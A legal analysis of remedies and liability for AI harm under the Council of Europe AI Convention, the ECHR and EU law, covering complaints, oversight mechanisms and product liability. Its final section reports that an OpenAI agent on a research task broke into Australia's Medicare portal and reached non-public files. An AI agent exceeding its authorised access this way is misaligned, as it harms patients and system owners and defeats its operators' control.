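Complainants are better placed in the election example. Providers of generative AI must mark synthetic content, and those whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A voter or campaign group that finds unmarked clips can now complain under Article 85 if it has grounds to think the provider broke this rule. If the system is part of a very large online platform, the European Commission's AI Office enforces the Act against the provider. The European Union's amendments allow the Office to use its investigative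 powers after such a complaint but do not require it to.

### If a state does nothing

Article 26 requires every Party to have at least one effective mechanism to oversee compliance with the Convention. It must work independently and impartially, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. If the family's government had adopted no measures, this body would be the natural place to complain. But under the Explanatory Report, functional independence is enough, so a unit inside a government department may qualify. Stoyanova adds that the report mentions independence from the executive and the legislature but not from companies, which may help write the technical standards.

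She also observes that the Convention does not link these mechanisms to Articles 14 and 15. Convention 108+, by contrast, gives its supervisory authorities power to issue decisions on violations and take part in legal proceedings. The AI Convention's Zero Draft of 2022 was closer to that model. It provided for national supervisory authorities whose procedures could lead to a ban on a system, but later drafts removed the bans and replaced "authorities" with "mechanisms".

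The commentary partly supplies the missing link by stating that a complaint under Article 14 may go to the oversight mechanism "referred to in Article 25". This must be a mistake for Article 26, since Article 25 is about international cooperation. The error is probably left over from the July 2023 draft, in which Article 25 covered oversight. But the word "may" leaves the choice to each Party.

Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference of the Parties, which consists of the Parties' own representatives and decides the format of the reports. Under Article 23, the Conference can also identify problems and hold public hearings. Its recommendations on interpretation are not binding, but the drafters expected Parties to take them into account in good faith. Stoyanova thinks that making such recommendations arguably involves some oversight, though Article 23 does not describe the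 Conference as an oversight body.

The Conference may also meet rarely. According to the Explanatory Report, it can be convened only at the request of a majority of the Parties or of the Committee of Ministers. But Article 23(3) of the treaty, which prevails over the report, also requires the Council of Europe's Secretary General to convene a meeting "whenever necessary".

The family cannot bring a complaint under the Convention to the Conference or any other international body. Another Party could object to the government's inaction, but Article 29 leaves the two Parties to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

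### The European Court of Human Rights

If the family lives in a Council of Europe member state, it can complain to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the available domestic remedies. Its complaint would have to rest on the European Convention on Human Rights, for example its provisions on private life, discrimination or the right to an effective remedy. The Court has no power to find a breach of the AI Convention.

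The Court could still use the AI Convention as an aid to interpretation. Stoyanova writes that the Court routinely uses outside sources, including other Council of Europe treaties, and expects the AI Convention's principles to help develop human rights law. Article 14(2) would probably be more useful to the family than Article 9. The family could argue that a remedy against an algorithmic decision is not effective without the information Article 14(2) describes. This argument is partly circular, because the AI Convention's drafters left much of the detail to existing human rights law, and the Court would be looking for that detail in the Convention.

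*Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights for a judicial seminar, lists the AI Convention among the relevant standards. The paper does not bind the Court, and it expressly avoids predicting how judges will decide AI cases. In *AI and Human Rights at the European Court of Human Rights* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Arnfinn Bårdsen, a judge at the Court, argued for proceeding case by case, building on existing judgments and the "living instrument" doctrine. Under that doctrine, the Court interprets the European Convention on Human Rights in light of present-day conditions.

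When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, the European Court of Human Rights had come closest to a judgment on AI harm in its cases on mass surveillance and in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), on facial recognition. *Glukhin* is arguably an AI case, since facial recognition seems to fit the AI Convention's definition of an AI system. No later judgment on AI harm has come to light, though the evidence for 2026 is limited. The Court's *Article 8* page, which lists new private life cases, shows none on AI among its entries from late April to early July 2026. The nearest is *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria*, in which a national security agency refused to disclose whether it held information on the applicants. A family that suspects it has been secretly scored is in a similar position.

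## Whether Article 9 requires liability for damage

An appeal could restore the family's benefits but still leave it owing late fees on three months of rent. To recover the fees, the family would need a claim for compensation against the city, the supplier or the developer. Article 9 does not mention liability, and a Party can probably comply without making anyone pay victims. There is a serious argument that Article 9 does require liability, though, and part of it is correct.

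### The argument for compulsory liability

Article 9 requires each Party to ensure that someone answers for adverse impacts. Ordinary compensation law often fails to do this for AI, because the injured person must prove that a particular defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the damage. The developer, the supplier and the user of a system may all have contributed to an error. Perhaps none of them can reconstruct how the system reached its output, and they hold whatever evidence exists. If claims regularly fail for these reasons, the people behind the harm do not answer for it, and on this argument a state that leaves such harm uncompensated has not complied with Article 9.

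The weak point in the argument that Article 9 requires liability for damage is the assumption that answering for harm means compensating the people harmed. In its commentary on Article 9, the Council of Europe wrote only that a Party's measures "may include" liability regimes. A regulator that can fine a company also makes it answerable, even though the fine goes to the treasury and not to the people harmed.

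Other evidence also suggests that Article 9 does not require liability for damage. The negotiators removed "legal liability" from the article. The drafters also wrote that the Convention does not expressly regulate the "economic and market aspects" of AI, and compensation between private parties is at least partly an economic matter. They took their definition of "public authority" from a 1984 Council of Europe recommendation on public liability, so they knew about the subject when they left it out of Article 9. The drafters did link adverse impacts to provisions such as Article 41 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets the Court award compensation, and a supporter of compulsory liability could rely on that link. But they cited Article 41 to explain what counts as a violation, and did not add that compensation must follow.

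Regulation, as well as liability, can address the difficulty of proof, because a regulator with the power to demand records can often establish what an individual claimant cannot. Specific duties on operators are a weaker substitute for liability. A duty to keep logs, for example, makes nobody answerable unless a court or official can act when the logs are missing.

The argument does work against a Party that has extended Article 9 to companies and relies on private claims alone. Suppose its government has no AI regulator and tells the Conference of the Parties that anyone harmed by a company's system can sue. If ten years of claims have failed because no claimant could get the evidence, the government has ensured very little accountability. It would have to make the claims winnable or find another way to hold companies to account.

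Laws other than Article 9 can also require compensation. If a mistaken face match leads to an unlawful arrest, Article 5(5) of the European Convention on Human Rights gives the detained person an enforceable right to compensation. Article 14 of the AI Convention confirms that this existing duty applies when AI is involved.

### What a claimant has to prove

Liability rules differ mainly in how much they require of the injured person. Suppose a hospital's triage software ranks a patient with sepsis as low priority, and the patient waits six hours, loses a leg, and sues the developer.

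| Type of rule | What the patient must prove | How the developer can avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | The developer was careless, the carelessness caused the low ranking, and the ranking caused the injury | Show that it took reasonable care |
| Strict liability for defective products | The software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the defect caused the injury | Prove a defence, for example that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |
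| Fault liability with presumed causation | The developer broke a relevant duty, the breach was reasonably likely to have affected the ranking, and the ranking caused the injury | Show that the breach did not affect the ranking |

The argument for fault liability is that careful developers do not pay for harm they could not reasonably have prevented. But fault is expensive to investigate when AI is involved. A patient harmed by triage software has to find out how a competent company would have tested it, obtain the developer's records and pay an expert to compare the developer's testing with that standard, all before knowing whether there is a case.

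Under strict liability, a court does not ask whether the developer was careless. Supporters argue that the developer profits from the software, can insure against the harm and knows best how to reduce it. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to fix risks that no court would have noticed. But a tool that saves many more patients than it harms could still lead to large claims, and a small company might decide not to sell it. The patient would also still have to prove that the software caused the loss of the leg, which might have happened anyway.

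Presumed causation is a compromise under which the patient still has to find the breach. It rewards good record-keeping, since a developer with full logs has a better chance of rebutting the presumption. But opacity affects developers too, so a company that broke a minor rule may be unable to show that the breach made no difference, and may have to pay for an injury it did not cause.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

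The EU is the obvious test of the argument because it is the only signatory known to have ratified. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), which recommended ratification, listed accountability and responsibility among the principles the AI Act already covers. The Act imposes duties and penalties on companies but contains no general rules on compensation. When the Commission checked the Convention against other EU policies, it discussed data protection, discrimination and political advertising but not product liability. It evidently did not think ratification required an AI liability law, because it withdrew its proposal for one the same year.

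That law was the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed in 2022. It would have left national fault rules in place and made them easier to use. Once a claimant had shown a plausible claim, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed a breach of the relevant duty of care. The directive also contained the presumption of causation described above. Because it built on national law, it could have helped with any damage that national law compensates, including discrimination in some countries.

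Accounts of the withdrawal differ in emphasis. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents it as part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments when Parliament debated the subject on 22 October 2026. He said that the Commission had supported the directive, but that the Council, where those governments sit, was reluctant and no agreement was in sight.

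In the same debate, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay if it explodes in someone's house. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The split did not follow party lines exactly, since the German conservative Axel Voss included liability requirements in his proposal for an international inspection regime.

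Kokalari's reply does not meet the objection of Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, who told an interviewer that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation. He is right about the victims, but the test under Article 9 is whether the company has to answer, and under the AI Act it sometimes does. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have reportedly received requests for information.

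The EU's position is weaker for high-risk systems because it has postponed many of the duties concerning them until December 2027. If the Convention entered into force in spring 2027, the EU would have to rely on other laws for some months to hold companies accountable for those systems. Its compensation rules would matter more during that period.

### Software as a product

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), gives claimants much of what the withdrawn directive offered, but for a narrower range of damage. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so older systems generally stay under the previous rules. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied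 outside commercial activity.

Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when they decide whether it is defective. A recital in the text published by the Council of the EU (2024) adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

The patient would still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes each stage easier:

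- Once the patient has made the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the software was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or malfunctioned obviously in normal use.
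- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties weakens the presumption based on safety rules, because a claimant cannot rely on a duty that does not yet apply. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the postponement affects this case, though medical device law may provide duties the claimant can rely on instead.

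The directive deals rather well with harm that has many contributors. The developer cannot reduce what it owes by blaming a nurse who should have noticed the sepsis. If several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim against an importer or the developer's authorised representative. None of these companies can exclude its liability by contract.

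A manufacturer has a significant defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. An AI developer could argue that nobody understands such models well enough to have predicted a particular failure. The recital on unexpected behaviour suggests that courts should be sceptical, but unlike the defence, it is not part of the directive's binding text. Countries can also depart from the defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany keeps it.

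Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many look likely to be late. With less than four months left, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, later announced a Bundestag vote on Germany's bill for 8 October, and a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that the bill had passed that week. Austria had held a consultation, but its government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. In a country that misses the deadline, claimants generally cannot invoke the directive directly against a private company. They depend on existing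 national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Discrimination, privacy and lost income

The directive compensates people for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used professionally. The patient's lost leg clearly qualifies, but the family's lost benefits do not because they are pure economic loss. According to the recitals, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not "by themselves" trigger liability.

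Those two words could allow a few claims. If a parent developed a depressive illness after the payments stopped, the illness would be a kind of damage the directive covers. But the parent would still have to persuade a court that software that misjudges fraud risk is unsafe, not merely inaccurate, and it seems doubtful that a court would agree. So the EU's strongest compensation rules for AI offer little help with the harms the Convention mainly addresses.

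Other EU laws provide for liability in some of these cases. Under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation can claim compensation, including for distress. The organisation that controlled the data escapes liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that a claimant must show damage as well as a breach, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. The family could therefore claim for even minor damage if the city had profiled it unlawfully. It would have no claim under Article 82 if the city had handled the family's data lawfully but reached a bad decision.

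If the model disadvantaged an ethnic minority, the family could also rely on the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, which covers welfare benefits. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to disprove it. The directive requires effective sanctions, which "may comprise" compensation. Like the drafters' "may include" in the commentary on Article 9, this wording leaves compensation optional.

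Together, these laws probably satisfy Article 9 for most harm to individuals, even without the AI Liability Directive. A company that causes loss without breaking data protection, equality or AI law may never have to pay compensation, but the Convention does not clearly require it to.

Switzerland will have to settle the same question before it ratifies. No known draft law shows whether its planned measures will include new liability rules.

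### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, which holds data on Australia's public health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was carrying out a health research task. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it accessed public and non-public files. The government did not learn of the breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable".

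The AI Convention did not apply because neither country was a Party. The United States has only signed it, and the Treaty Database does not list Australia as a signatory. But we can still suppose, for illustration, that the Convention had bound both countries.

The answer would depend first on what was in the files. If they held only aggregate statistics, the breach may have had no adverse impact on anyone's rights, and Article 9 might not apply at all. If they held patient records, the intrusion into private life would probably count as an adverse impact even if nobody misused the records.

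OpenAI would be the obvious company to hold to account, for how it had restricted and monitored the agent. The United States would not be responsible for the breach merely because OpenAI is American, but if it had extended Article 9 to companies, it would need a way to hold OpenAI to account. If the agent was still in development, the exclusion for research would probably not apply, because an agent that can open patient records on a live government system can interfere with human rights.

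The agency that ran the portal may have secured it badly. But running an ordinary website is not a lifecycle activity, so any duty to answer for weak security would have to come from other law.

OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach is a separate problem. It did not cause the intrusion, but it left officials unable to check what the agent had seen. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the agent may have compromised three other government systems. A Party could require companies to report such incidents and penalise those that do not. Without such a rule, a prime minister can do little more than complain. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. This put pressure on the company but carried no penalty.

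Compensation would add little in this case, even under rules like the EU's. An agent that reads or copies files does not destroy or corrupt them, and the Council of the EU expressly distinguishes data leaks from the damage its product liability rules cover. The Australian government could not claim under those rules anyway, because only natural persons can. Patients whose records the agent had opened would have a better chance of compensation under a rule like Article 82 of the GDPR, if somebody told them about the breach.
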